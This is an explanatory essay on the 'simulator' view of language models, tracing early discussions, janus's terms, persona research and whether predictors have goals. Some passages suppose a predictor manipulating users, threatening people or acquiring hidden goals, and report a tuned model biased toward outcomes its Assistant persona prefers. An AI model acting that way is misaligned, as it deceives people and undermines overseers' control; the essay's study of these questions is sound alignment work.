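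The engine's scores measure how good a move is for the player, while GPT-3's probabilities estimate what would come next in text that people wrote. This difference alone does not set GPT-3's tree apart, because a network that learned to predict the moves of human chess players would also estimate what people do next, and its tree would still contain only chess.

The distinction between an uncertain present and an uncertain future works better. Every piece in a chess position is visible, so its branches differ only in what happens next. A passage of prose also leaves open what is already true. Poker is a harder case, because the opponent's cards are hidden and a poker program has to allow for every possible hand. But a player who holds two cards knows, before any more cards are dealt, that the opponent has one of 1,225 possible hands. There is no such list for the mentor, who might be a traitor,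 a ghost, the hero's father or a character in somebody else's dream. Each possibility brings different motives and different rules for what can happen next.

The best reply is therefore that language models are special because of what the branches can contain, not because they branch. "Multiverse" is a poor word for this because it describes the shape of the tree, while janus's later term, "simulator", emphasizes the contents.

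## Descriptions of GPT-3 as a model of many characters before September 2022

janus was not the only person to notice that a language model's characters can have aims the model does not seem to share. Several people described part of this between 2019 and 2022, usually while they were thinking about something else, such as how to build a safe oracle or how to design an online forum.

### Two hopeful proposals from 2019

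In *Implications of GPT-2* (2019), which is only a few sentences long, the LessWrong user Gurkenglas imagined a Turing test in which a human judge writes one half of a conversation and a future GPT writes the other. If the model passed, people could immediately use it to play AI safety researchers in a scheme called HCH. In HCH, a person working on a hard question can put smaller questions to copies of themselves, and each copy can consult more copies. Four levels, with three consultations each, would take 40 conversations (1 + 3 + 9 + 27). Gurkenglas noted that generating text takes much less computing than training the model, so a large group of such researchers might be feasible to run.

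Gurkenglas also thought that this route to superintelligence did not automatically lead to utility maximizers, agents that always choose the action that scores highest on some measure of value, and that it did not look like Drexler's collection of narrow services.

Passing the Turing test is doubtful evidence that a model can do alignment research, because a model can pass by writing like an ordinary person, and most people can't do alignment research. One commenter doubted that GPT-2 could even reliably find the median of five small numbers. Someone suggested a prompt that announces the transcript of a passing Turing test, but another commenter thought it would be better to announce a conversation between two people, since some of the text in real Turing test transcripts comes from much dumber programs. Someone replied that somebody should develop a theory of which prompts are useful and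 safe.

Commenters also debated whether the model might have a goal after all. One worried that training could produce a system that wanted its current prediction to get a perfect score. Such a system might write something that caused people to run it many more times on the same input, in conditions where that prediction would be perfect. Because it couldn't tell the runs apart, it could then expect to be in one where its prediction was perfect. The reply was that training rewards only immediate accuracy, and that nothing calculates a score once training is over. The worried commenter eventually decided that the problem was one of inner optimizers, networks that happen to acquire a goal of their own during training, and nobody in the thread showed that training could not produce one.

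In July 2019, Steve Byrnes, a physicist who was new to AI safety, proposed a system that would model the world without any concept of itself, in a post called *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*. He soon decided that this restriction was unnecessary and replaced the post with *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, which considers AI trained entirely by self-supervised learning. In this kind of training, a system learns to predict hidden parts of its data from the rest, as in next-token prediction.

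Byrnes pointed out that reinforcement learning trains a system's knowledge and actions together, whereas self-supervised learning produces little more than a model of the world, and people can decide afterwards how to use it. Byrnes wanted to use such a model as an oracle. The developers would fix the training data in advance and stop all learning before anyone asked a question. Users would ask only about imaginary situations, such as how someone might design a better solar cell in a world without advanced AI.

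Byrnes thought it unlikely that a system trained to predict files would try to get easier files, perhaps by threatening people until they gave it nothing but zeros. Training only corrects the network's predictions for passages it has already seen, and a habit of seeking easier passages would not help with that. Even if the habit appeared by chance, later training would be just as likely to remove it.

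Byrnes lost some confidence in this argument within weeks. *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions*, from 20 August 2019, describes how a predictor could go wrong if people put it in an interactive setting. It might model the effects of its own answers on the world and begin to give manipulative answers. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail can come true because the bank's customers read it. By the time he wrote *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* in 2021, Byrnes had come to think that advanced AI would probably need reinforcement learning too, and he had moved on to other work.

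Byrnes treated human writers mainly as an obstacle, because a system trained on their text will predict what a flawed person might say about a subject, but the user wants the truth. He suggested marking reliable texts during training and putting the same mark on the user's question. In a comment, he imagined putting a special token in the 50 clearest and most insightful journal articles ever written. The posts on "conditioning generative models" explored a similar idea in 2022.

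Charlie Steiner, who commented on the post, doubted that this would be enough. Steiner guessed that if people trained "GPT-3", which did not exist yet, on medical textbooks and asked it for a cure for Alzheimer's disease, it would tell them what humans had said about curing it. Byrnes replied with the example of an article describing a treated cell under a microscope. A better understanding of biology would help a system predict that description, Byrnes argued, even if the system already understood biology better than any person. Steiner answered that a system trained on untrustworthy human writing about a subject would learn to be untrustworthy about it too. Byrnes seems to be right about text such as laboratory reports, whose content depends largely on reality, and Steiner about text such as opinions on a cure, which can be predicted mostly from knowledge of the person who holds them.

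### Chalmers's chameleon and engine

On 30 July 2020 the philosophy blog Daily Nous published *Philosophers On GPT-3 (updated with replies by GPT-3)*, a set of short comments by nine philosophers, including Zimmermann and Askell. David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind at New York University, wrote that GPT-3 "does not look much like an agent" and did not seem to have goals or preferences beyond completing text. He compared it to a chameleon that can take the shape of many different agents, or perhaps an engine that can drive them. If it was an engine, he added, perhaps people should look for agency and consciousness in the systems it drives.

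A chameleon is still the same animal when it changes colour, so that comparison suggests there is something behind the appearance that might have wants of its own. The engine comparison suggests only a part that a car needs in order to move, with no destination of its own. OpenAI had used the chameleon comparison to describe GPT-2's style, but Chalmers was talking about agents.

Chalmers wrote only a few sentences on this and did not explain how GPT-3 comes to act as one agent rather than another. Amanda Askell, a researcher at OpenAI and another of the nine, came closer to an explanation. She wrote that GPT-3 has no coherent identity or set of beliefs across contexts, because many different agents wrote the text it learned from. If the prompt is "Hi, I'm Sarah and I like science", GPT-3 will call itself Sarah and speak well of science. If the prompt instead introduces Bob, who says that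 science is nonsense, it will write as Bob and speak badly of science. Reynolds and McDonell's "superposition of authors", published the following year, is a more general version of this explanation.

Regina Rini, also in the collection, called GPT-3 "a statistically abstracted representation of the contents of millions of minds", in a passage quoted by Princeton CITP's *GPT-3 Raises Complex Questions for Philosophy and Policy*. When GPT-3 speaks, she wrote, "it is only us speaking". Her description identifies where the text comes from but leaves out the differences between speakers. Sarah and Bob both come from "us", but a user needs to know which of them is talking to predict what GPT-3 will write next.

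The LessWrong question *Is the work on AI alignment relevant to GPT* came from someone who did not follow alignment research in any depth but had noticed that much of it concerned an AI's goals, its utility function, its ability to deceive, and categories such as Tool AI and Oracle AI. To the person asking, none of these seemed to apply to GPT-3, which was just a very large model for predicting text. Perhaps GPT-3 could be understood in cognitive terms, but somebody would have to show this before the formal work on AI safety became relevant.

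The question described the mismatch clearly but proposed no replacement for the old terms. It also left out the characters, which have some of the missing items. GPT-3 can write a villain who has a goal and lies to achieve it, even if the network does not share that goal.

### Lemoine's "system for generating chatbots"

LaMDA was a Google language model tuned for conversation, not a base model. In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, said publicly that he believed it was sentient, and Google dismissed him the following month. Lemoine described LaMDA as "not a chatbot" but "a system for generating chatbots", though most of the coverage said he thought a chatbot was a person. As best he could tell, LaMDA was a sort of hive mind made up of all the chatbots it could create. He said some of them were little more intelligent than an animated paperclip, while others were very intelligent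 and aware of the larger "society of mind" they lived in.

Lemoine was right to distinguish the system from the chatbots and to say that the chatbots could differ greatly in ability. His claim about a hive mind is weak because his evidence came from individual conversations, and no conversation could show that the possible chatbots formed a single mind. Sarah and Bob, for example, don't combine into one person with a view on science. A chatbot's description of the society it lives in is also poor evidence, since a character can describe a society that doesn't exist.

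LaMDA's answers depended heavily on the prompt. In Lemoine's published transcript, he told LaMDA that he assumed it would like more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked whether this was true. It said yes. When the Washington Post reporter Nitasha Tiku asked LaMDA whether it thought of itself as a person, it said no, and called itself a dialogue agent. Lemoine said Tiku had never treated it like a person, so it thought she wanted a robot. This explanation fits his own conversation equally well, since his question presupposed that LaMDA was sentient.

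### Populating a forum that does not exist yet

In *Social Simulacra*, Park, Popowski and colleagues (2022) wanted to show designers of online communities a full community before anyone had joined it. Designers usually test their ideas on a small group, but many problems appear only when a community has grown. Rules that work for 20 friendly volunteers may fail as soon as strangers arrive and start fighting or advertising.

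The designer gives the system a description of the community's purpose, its rules and a few example members. GPT-3 uses the examples to generate many more, potentially thousands, then writes their posts and their replies to one another. For a forum about repairing old radios, the generated members might include a retired engineer, a beginner with a broken set from a flea market, and someone who insults beginners. The designer can change a rule and generate the forum again, or step into a conversation as a moderator and see how the members react. The designer can also generate several versions of the same conversation, much as a Loom user would.

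Park and colleagues relied on GPT-3's training data already containing a great deal of both good and bad social media behaviour. A model that could write only polite, helpful replies would have been much less useful to designers, who also needed to see trolling.

To test whether the conversations were believable, the researchers recreated Reddit communities that were too new to be in GPT-3's training data. They showed people pairs of conversations, one real and one generated, and asked which was which. People chose wrongly in 41% of pairs, while random guessing would have been wrong in 50%. In a separate study, 16 designers used the system and found things in their designs that they wanted to change.

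The 41% figure is good evidence that a single generated conversation can pass for a real one, but not that a generated community would behave like the real one. Each conversation could be believable even if the model produced twice as many trolls as the forum would attract, or never produced an argument that would later divide its members. A designer could still learn something from a believable troll, and Park and colleagues offered the system as a way to explore what might happen rather than to predict it.

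### Where the accounts differed

Nearly all of these writers doubted that the model had goals, but some had better reasons than others. Byrnes and the defenders of Gurkenglas's proposal argued from how training works. Chalmers and the LessWrong questioner described how GPT-3 looked from outside, which is weaker evidence because a system could have a goal that rarely shows in its output. Chalmers also made an exception for completing text, which allows for Gwern's picture of GPT as an agent that only wants to play roles. Lemoine clearly disagreed, reporting that LaMDA wanted, among other things, to be asked for its consent before experiments.

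Only Chalmers and Lemoine really addressed whether agency belongs to the model or to its characters. Chalmers tentatively placed it in the systems that GPT-3 drives, while Lemoine attributed minds to both the model and its characters. Park and colleagues did not need to decide, because their troll characters only had to write like trolls.

The writers considered different ways in which GPT-3's characters might resemble real people. Gurkenglas needed a character that could pass for some human being, preferably a good researcher. Chalmers mentioned that GPT-3 had produced a plausible and disconcerting interview with him, but this was one person's reaction to an imitation of himself. Park and colleagues wanted a believable crowd, and only they ran an experiment. Their result is weak evidence about the other two cases, since inventing a convincing stranger is easier than predicting what Chalmers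 would say.

### What janus had read

In "Simulators", janus quoted Gurkenglas's post in full and called it the earliest discussion known to janus of what would happen if this kind of training really worked. janus also quoted Chalmers with approval. janus had only recently found the LessWrong question, and gave a "belated answer" that much of the older alignment work was relevant but could not be applied to GPT without adjustment. janus also used Lemoine's description as an example of confusion about what LaMDA was.

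"Social Simulacra" came out in August 2022, a few weeks before janus's essay. janus later edited the essay to mention the paper as the first published work janus had seen that discussed GPT in these terms. The paper probably came out too late to influence the essay's main idea. janus later wrote that most of the ideas in the essay had formed about two years earlier, and Reynolds and McDonell's 2021 papers already contain some of them.

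The essay did not mention Byrnes. On 3 September 2022, the day after janus published it, a commenter linked to Byrnes's posts from 2019. These are consistent with what janus had said about Gurkenglas, who had posted earlier, but Byrnes had described in much more detail how such a system might be trained and used. Another commenter brought up Steiner's old remark about Alzheimer's disease, and janus agreed that it described an important difficulty in getting GPT to do hard intellectual work. janus still thought that a sufficiently powerful model might find a cure, perhaps because it had learned better abstractions than people have and could reach in a short step what would take humans many steps and new experiments.

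## What "simulator" and "simulacrum" mean

Chalmers had suggested looking for agency in the systems that GPT-3 drives instead of in GPT-3 itself. *Simulators* turned this suggestion into a pair of terms, calling the model the simulator and whatever appears in the text it generates a simulacrum (plural simulacra). "Simulacrum" is an old word for an image or likeness, and the French philosopher Jean Baudrillard had already paired it with "simulation" in the title of his book *Simulacra and Simulation*, which the essay quotes.

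Janus used "simulator" to mean any model that has learned to predict its data and that people use to generate more of it. The data can be text, code, pixels or the states of a game, and the design of the network doesn't matter. A simulacrum can be a character, but also a conversation, a rock or a storm.

Janus tested the name by giving GPT a list of short definitions of agents, oracles, genies and tools and letting it define "simulators". GPT wrote that a simulator aims only at realism, though it might generate agents and oracles in the process. The list left an obvious gap for GPT to fill, so the test is weak evidence about the word itself. Janus added a second requirement, that a simulation imitates a process over time and so must run forward step by step.

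### One rule, many patterns

The essay illustrates the distinction with Conway's Game of Life, which runs on a grid of square cells, each live or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. All other cells are dead at the next step. One pattern of five live cells, called a glider, returns to its original shape after four steps, one square further along a diagonal. The rule does not mention gliders or movement. It applies whether a glider is going left or right, and it still holds if two gliders collide and vanish. Janus compared GPT to the rule and a piece of its text to the glider.

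The essay's main comparison is between GPT and the laws of physics. A student's failure on an exam doesn't show that the laws of physics can't produce a passing answer, since another student can pass the same exam under the same laws. Janus thought that people overlooked this when they judged GPT by a single prompt, and so kept discovering abilities that earlier tests had missed.

Janus warned that the comparison with physics does not fully hold for knowledge. The laws of physics contain no chemistry answers, so whatever a student knows is in the student's brain, which is part of what the laws act on. In GPT-3, most of the knowledge is in the network, which corresponds to the laws. A full window of 2,048 tokens, from a vocabulary of about 50,000, can hold at most 32,000 bits, or four kilobytes, while the network has 175 billion parameters. A chemist in a story knows chemistry mainly because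 the network learned it, so if every chemist the network can write fails a chemistry exam, it is reasonable to attribute the failure to the network.

### The simulation objective

Janus used "simulation objective" to mean the goal of matching the probabilities of what comes next at any point in the training data. Log loss serves this goal because its average is lowest when the network outputs the true probabilities. Statisticians call a penalty with this property a proper scoring rule.

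Suppose that after a certain passage the next word is "door" 70% of the time and "letter" 30% of the time. If a network gives "door" the probability q and "letter" the rest, its average penalty is

L(q) = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

The average loss is 0.611 nats for a report of 0.7, 0.765 for 0.9, and 0.693 for 0.5 (a nat is the unit of log loss when the logarithm is natural). The overconfident network, which reports 0.9, has a lower loss than one reporting 0.7 when "door" comes next, 0.105 instead of 0.357. But its loss is higher when "letter" comes next, 2.303 instead of 1.204, and on average this outweighs the reduction. The slope of the formula, −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), is zero only at q = 0.7, so every other report has a higher average loss. The loss at 0.7 is still above zero because the passage does not settle which word comes next.

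Other penalties would encourage exaggeration. If the penalty were 1 − q for the word that came up, it would average 0.42 for a reported probability of 0.7, 0.34 for 0.9, and only 0.30 for certainty. A network trained this way would always predict "door", and its stories would never contain the letter.

If a model's probabilities for single tokens are accurate, its probabilities for whole texts are too, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Janus concluded that as training improves a model, its rollouts become harder to tell from the training data. In practice, small errors add up. If a network's average penalty is only 0.01 nats per token above the minimum, the excess over 1,000 tokens is 10 nats. A typical real passage of that length is then about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times as likely under the true probabilities as under the network's. Long rollouts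 can therefore be easy to detect for someone who knows both sets of probabilities, even when every prediction is nearly right.

The objective describes what training rewards, but a trained network may not fully implement it. Janus therefore called GPT a simulator only "insofar as it is inner-aligned", meaning to the extent that the network does implement the objective. The essay also left two difficulties open. A prompt omits much of what led a real writer to choose the next word, such as a photograph the writer was describing. And several rules might fit the training data equally well but give different predictions for prompts unlike anything in it.

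### From prediction to rollout

The simulation comes from the generation loop, which at each step samples a token x and adds it to the text s:

xₜ ~ P(x | sₜ), sₜ₊₁ = sₜ + xₜ

The network can also continue the new text, so the loop can run indefinitely. A network that labels photographs cannot do this, because the label "cat" is not another photograph. GPT-3 applies the same rule at every step and in every story, and only the text changes.

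As Reynolds and McDonell had pointed out, the text leaves most of its world undescribed. The model supplies a detail, such as the colour of the captain's eyes, only if the story mentions it. Janus called such simulations "lazily-rendered" and thought they changed what to expect from AI. GPT-3 suggested that records of what people write might be enough to create convincing virtual people, whereas futurists had usually imagined that this would require a detailed copy of a brain.

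### Opposed characters, narrators and weather

Suppose GPT-3 continues a story in which a smuggler tries to get a crate across a border and a customs officer tries to stop it. One network writes both characters, often in alternate lines, and it may give the smuggler a higher probability of success in a comedy and the officer a higher one in a cautionary tale. The two characters are simulacra, and the opposed aims belong to them. Both can disappear when the scene changes, whether or not either has succeeded.

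The narrator is a simulacrum too, even without a name. If the narration is sarcastic about the officer in the first paragraph, it will probably stay sarcastic. Janus also wrote of a "virtual author" behind the characters, with intentions of its own. The virtual author may want the smuggler caught on the last page for the sake of justice, even though the smuggler wants to avoid capture. This author is not the simulator, because the next prompt may imply a different author.

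The rain in the story is a simulacrum without aims. If it starts in the second paragraph, the officer's coat is likely to be wet in the fourth. But the rain follows patterns in how people write about rain, so it may start at a funeral and stop when the plot requires a clear view. *Taming Simulators* (Bereska and Gavves, 2023) illustrates the same range with two prompts. One produces a speaker who urges an audience to recycle, and the other produces a quiet forest with a stream, which has no aims.

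The question "Is GPT an agent?" therefore has several answers. The smuggler behaves like an agent and the rain does not, while the claim that the network itself has no goals needs a separate argument. Janus listed other questions with the same ambiguity, including whether GPT has superhuman knowledge, and left them to the reader. The network learned from far more text than anyone could read, but a character normally shows only the knowledge that suits its role.

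"Does GPT know this?" is a harder question, because every prompt sets up a speaker or document, so there is no neutral way to ask. In a later comment on *Simulators*, Charlie Steiner proposed treating GPT less like a person and more like a compression algorithm, which knows a fact well if simple starting conditions lead to it. Knowledge is then a matter of degree. Almost any prompt about French geography will produce Paris as the capital, while an obscure date might appear only after a careful imitation of an encyclopedia entry. A prompt that contains the answer or a long series of hints doesn't show that GPT knows the fact well, because such a prompt isn't simple.

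### BERT, GANs and SimCity

Janus accepted that the category has fuzzy edges and ended the essay with a table comparing GPT with similar systems on six properties. GPT learns by predicting parts of its data from other parts, and its training pushes it towards the true probabilities. It generates rollouts, is distinct from the things it simulates, and produces random results. It also treats its input as partial evidence about a situation.

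| System | Learns by predicting its data | Simulation objective | Rollouts | Distinct from its simulacra | Random | Input is evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Network that predicts the next state of an environment | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| BERT | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Behaviour cloning | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
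| GANs, diffusion models | yes | uncertain | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Human imagination | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Physics, SimCity | no | not applicable | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Game of Life | no | not applicable | yes | yes | no | no |

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, learned to fill in missing words using the text on both sides. Like GPT, it predicts text, but it does not naturally continue a passage. A program could make it do so by repeatedly adding a blank to the end for BERT to fill, so this distinction depends partly on how people use the model. The entry for behaviour cloning, which trains a model to copy recorded actions, reflects the usual assumption that the model copies a single demonstrator.

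A GAN, or generative adversarial network, trains two networks against each other: a generator that produces samples and a discriminator that classifies samples as real or generated. The generator never sees the real data and learns only from how well its samples pass as real. Janus described a GAN for anime pictures that always drew characters with their hands hidden. Hands are hard to draw, and the generator could leave them out because its training didn't dictate what each picture had to show. A network trained with log loss can't avoid hands this way, because the training data determine what it must predict. If it gives hands too low a probability, its loss increases whenever they appear in the data. A perfect GAN might still end up matching the data, so the table has a question mark under the simulation objective.

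The city-building game SimCity produces rollouts with many different things in them, but it treats its input as complete. If the player has not built a fire station, the city has none. When a story about a town doesn't mention a fire station, the town could usually still have one, and GPT-3 may introduce it on the next page. Physics also treats its input as complete, so GPT differs on this point from physics, the essay's main comparison.

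### A weak reading and a strong one

"GPT is a simulator" can mean two things. On the weak reading, text sampled from GPT changes from step to step under rules the network has learned. On the strong reading, the network predicts the next word by running an internal model of the world or of the writer's mind.

A tide table shows that a calculation can predict how something behaves without modelling the process that causes the behaviour. To make one, people can fit a sum of regular waves to past measurements at a harbour and extend it into the future. The predicted level rises and falls much as the sea does, but the calculation does not model the movement of the water.

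The essay mostly supports the weak reading. It compares GPT with a rule, and text with the things that change under the rule. Neither comparison depends on what happens inside the network. Steiner took the same view in a comment, writing that the "world" of the simulation is the text, and that it would be a mistake to suppose that GPT represents the physical state of the Earth and works out what comes next.

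Some passages seem to claim more. Janus wrote that training pushes a model to "reverse-engineer the (semantic) physics of the training distribution", and that a model whose loss kept falling would have to learn every pattern in language, including planning and common sense. But "semantic" suggests rules about meaning rather than atoms, and the argument is about what a model would have to learn if it improved without limit, which GPT-3 was nowhere near doing.

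Bereska and Gavves turned the strong reading into an explicit hypothesis. They wrote that a model that predicts text will "simulate the causal processes underlying the text creation" if training optimizes it strongly enough. They argued that predicting a conversation may require simulating the thoughts behind it. That seems right, but it doesn't show that a model will simulate them, since simpler methods can often predict the same words, as with the rain. The hypothesis is also hard to refute, because a model that fails to simulate the causes might just need more training. LessWrong's summary page, *Simulator Theory*, similarly describes what language models simulate as the mechanics of the process that produced their training text.

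### Role-play and twenty questions

Reynolds and McDonell returned to the subject with Murray Shanahan, a researcher at DeepMind and Imperial College London. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) brought janus's terms to a wider academic audience. It defined the simulator as the base model together with the sampling routine and the user interface. This is more exact than calling GPT the simulator, because a network that nobody samples from produces no simulacra. The paper also kept to the weak reading and explicitly took no position on whether a network represents its characters internally.

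Their best example is the game of twenty questions. A player asks a chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it. A human would choose an object and stick to it, but the chatbot has not written anything down, so each answer only has to fit the earlier ones. After ten answers, a teapot, a lamp and a vase might all still be possible. If the player gives up, the chatbot might say it was thinking of a teapot, and the transcript will look as if it had chosen the teapot at the start. If the player then regenerates that last reply, the chatbot may say it was thinking of a vase.

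Shanahan and colleagues argued that a chatbot's character is usually unsettled in the same way. The conversation so far fits many characters, and each new line rules some of them out. Developers could avoid the problem in the game by having the model write its object in hidden text. A longer description in the prompt would similarly narrow the range of characters.

They also used regeneration to distinguish kinds of false statement. A model whose training ended before Argentina won the football World Cup in December 2022 might say that France are the champions. If it gives the same answer in every sample, the network probably has outdated information and the character is sincere. If it names a different country each time, it is making up the answer. A character who is lying may also be consistent, but a good liar adapts to the listener. In their example, a dishonest car dealer misleads one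 buyer about a car's age and another about its mileage, depending on what each already knows, so a person who plays both buyers can expose the dealer.

This test is less reliable for tuned models. The tuned GPT-3 that Alexander described almost always gave 63 when asked for a random number, so tuning can make answers consistent even when no fact determines them. Shanahan and colleagues wrote mainly about base models and warned that fine-tuning might start to break down the distinction between simulator and simulacra.

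### Personas inside later models

Later researchers mostly write about "personas". *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the characteristics that persist across everything one speaker writes, such as traits, values and style. The same person may write formally at work and casually to friends, but someone who knows the persona and the situation can predict the behaviour. The term is narrower than "simulacrum", which also covers things without a persona, such as rain.

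Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, applied the idea to the assistants of Anthropic, the AI company where they work. They credited janus, Shanahan and others with the basic idea. On their account, a base model learns to write in many different personas, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. When a user talks to Claude, the user is mainly dealing with this character. They compared the Assistant to Linda and David, two colleagues in a story written by one of Anthropic's base models. David wants the same job as Linda and gives her a lukewarm reference. They argued that it is sensible to discuss what David wants, even for someone who doubts that the network wants anything.

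All this would be consistent with the weak reading even if nothing in the network corresponded to a character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) searched three tuned models for internal activity that did correspond to characters. They chose 275 roles, such as bard, consultant and ghost, and wrote five instructions for each. They asked 240 questions under each instruction, which gave 1,200 answers per role. They recorded each model's internal activity during the answers, averaged it for each role, and looked for the directions in which the averages differed most.

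The main direction was very similar in all three models. Consultants and reviewers were near one end, bards and ghosts were near the other, and the default Assistant was almost at the consultants' end. When the researchers pushed a model's activity away from the Assistant, it became more likely to say that it really was the character in its instructions. The direction therefore affects what the model does and is not just a by-product of the text.

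Lu and colleagues also examined the base version of one of the models and found nearly the same directions there. They used text written by the tuned version, so this shows that the base network distinguishes between characters when processing text, but not necessarily that it would write them the same way. The result still fits the idea that tuning draws on characters already in the base model. The directions explained only 19% to 34% of the variation in activity during ordinary Assistant answers, and much of the rest probably reflects the subject and grammar of the text.

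Two other experiments connect the Assistant with characters in stories. In April 2026, Anthropic described an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, and researchers recorded the network's activity as it processed the stories. The resulting patterns also affected the Assistant's behaviour. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that training a model on third-person stories about people can change the Assistant. For example, if helpful, friendly characters in the stories often talk about crows, the Assistant may start to do so too, even though none of the stories are about the Assistant.

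These results suggest that the networks contain reusable representations of character traits, which goes beyond the weak reading. But they are far from supporting the strong reading, because a direction that separates consultants from ghosts is not a working model of a consultant's mind, let alone the consultant's office.

The terms also leave open how much of a character's speech the network treats as true. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) tested this with probes, simple classifiers trained to tell true statements from false ones using a network's internal activity. When prompting or light fine-tuning gave models historical personas, their answers suited the persona, but the probes' readings hardly changed. More intensive character training began to shift the readings, most clearly in the larger model. A probe may pick up something that only correlates with truth,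 but the result suggests that whether the model knows something doesn't always depend on which character is speaking.

Tuned models may not be simulators in janus's strict sense. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a person is about to flip a coin. Heads means the Assistant will solve a probability problem, and tails means it will write a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The model had to continue the person's words, not the Assistant's. It gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%, while the base model usually gave each about 50% across 50 versions of the test. A faithful predictor of ordinary text would not favor the outcome an AI assistant would like. The Assistant's preferences may have come to influence everything the model writes, or the network may have acquired preferences of its own.

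Philosophers disagree about whether a simulacrum can have a mind. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) defends realism, the view that the characters in conversations with language models exist and have beliefs, desires and intentions, and that their earlier mental states cause later ones. It contrasts this with illusionism, the view that the characters do not exist and so cannot believe or want anything. The probe results are awkward for a simple version of realism. Suppose a model plays an ancient astronomer who says that the Sun circles the Earth, but the network's internal measure of truth does not change. A realist who thinks the astronomer believes this would have to locate the belief somewhere else, perhaps in how the astronomer argues in the rest of the conversation.

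## Whether a simulator has goals of its own

Whatever a character may want, janus thought that the network writing it has no goals. This would be good news if true. By the argument from instrumental convergence, an agent with almost any goal has reason to protect itself and gather resources, so a powerful predictor without goals would lack one of the main features that make people fear powerful AI. Janus made the case in several parts of "Simulators", and it comes to this:

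1. Training scores each of GPT's predictions against text that somebody has already written.
2. GPT's predictions do not affect which text it sees later in training.
3. So training never rewards GPT for making text easier to predict, gaining resources or avoiding shutdown.
4. GPT will write agents with opposite aims, and its training gives it no stake in which of them succeeds.
5. So the goals in its output belong to the characters, and GPT itself is not an agent.

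This argument is about base models such as GPT-3. Today's leading systems are also trained with extensive reinforcement learning, and the first two premises are false for that kind of training. So even if the argument is right about GPT-3, it does not show that those systems lack goals.

### Why it matters that the text is fixed

In the earlier example, "door" follows a passage 70% of the time and "letter" 30%, and the network's average penalty is lowest when it gives "door" a probability of 0.7. Suppose that training instead scored the network on words it had sampled itself. If it gave "door" the probability q, it would also write "door" with probability q, and its average penalty would be

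−q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q)

This is 0.61 at q = 0.7, 0.33 at q = 0.9, and zero at q = 1. The network would do best to write "door" every time, because text that never varies is trivial to predict. It can't do this in ordinary training, because a human author has already chosen the word.

Janus called this kind of training "deontological", after the ethical theories that judge an action by rules rather than by its results. The training also gives GPT a limited form of corrigibility, which means that an AI system willingly lets people correct it or turn it off. Training doesn't make GPT favor being turned off, but it gives GPT no reason to resist, or to take control of its prompt from the user.

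GPT-3's own output is a possible exception to the second premise. By 2021 GPT-3 was producing billions of words a day, and some of them must have ended up on the web, where later models learned from them. But OpenAI had already finished training GPT-3, so the effect of a habit on later models' data could not strengthen that habit in GPT-3.

The step from the third premise to the conclusion is weaker. A network might acquire a goal without being rewarded for it, and training would remove the goal only if it made the predictions worse. Janus accepted that this could happen and added that the goal might have nothing to do with predicting text.

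Janus also argued that a goal is a poor description of GPT's training data. Any behaviour fits some goal if the goal is contrived enough, so what matters is whether the description is useful. The people in the data seldom pursue their aims well, and their aims conflict. Many predictions, such as the year in a date, are not choices. Log loss rewards a network for spreading its probabilities when it is unsure, whereas an agent that is unsure which action is best has no general reason to act at random.

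### The prediction orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, so a brilliant agent might want only to make paperclips. Janus added the assumption that a model can in principle predict any agent, and derived the prediction orthogonality thesis, which says that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents that pursue any goal with any degree of skill up to the model's limit.

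A model can't reliably write the moves of a chess player whose moves are better than any it can work out, but it can imitate any weaker player. It can write a beginner's blunders, and a better model will write them more accurately. It can also predict things that have no goals, such as the weather.

The thesis follows from its premises as a claim about what is possible. But it doesn't follow that GPT-3, which learned from one sample of human text, can simulate every agent or will simulate them all equally often. An agent with alien aims may resemble nothing in the data, and GPT-3 would probably simulate it as something from science fiction.

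The thesis also assumes inner alignment, as janus noted. Suppose a network acquired a preference for stories in which honest people prosper. It would give the customs officer better odds against the smuggler than the data justify. This bias would raise its log loss, so further training would tend to correct it, but only where it affected predictions on the training text. The bias might survive in prompts unlike anything in the data. Claude Sonnet 4.5 strongly expected the coin to land the way the Assistant would like, which looks like a bias of this kind, though in a tuned model. Beth Barnes, an alignment researcher, later suggested that a model might also absorb an agent it was simulating.

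### A villain whose plot must fail

If the thesis is right, the network should write against a character's interests whenever the story calls for it. Suppose the prompt is most of an adventure novel in which a brilliant villain plans to flood a city and has just explained the plan to the captive hero. In such novels, the villain nearly always overlooks something. A network that shared the villain's aim would fix the flaw, but a good predictor will give a high probability to a disloyal guard or a badly tied rope, even if it could have written a plan that worked. If the user moves the villain to a bleak political thriller, the same network may write an ending in which the plan succeeds.

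Someone might object that the villain fails because another agent, the author, wants the villain to fail. Janus replied that GPT also learns this pattern from accounts of real life, in which ambitious people often fail because they are overconfident.

The example is evidence against the idea that the network adopts the goals of whichever character is speaking, but not against the idea that it is an agent that wants to tell the story convincingly, because such an agent would also make the villain fail.

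### Gwern's role-player

According to janus, Gwern said that heavy users of GPT come to see it as an agent that cares only about playing many different roles.

One advantage of the description is that a single aim, to play the current role well, covers the smuggler, the customs officer and the doomed villain. The description also fits how quickly GPT-3 settled into a role. In 2022 Gwern gave GPT-3 the prompt "Gwern says", only about four tokens long, and it went on to recommend some essays on rationality, which it credited to the wrong author. The subject was about right for Gwern, and a longer prompt would have narrowed the role further.

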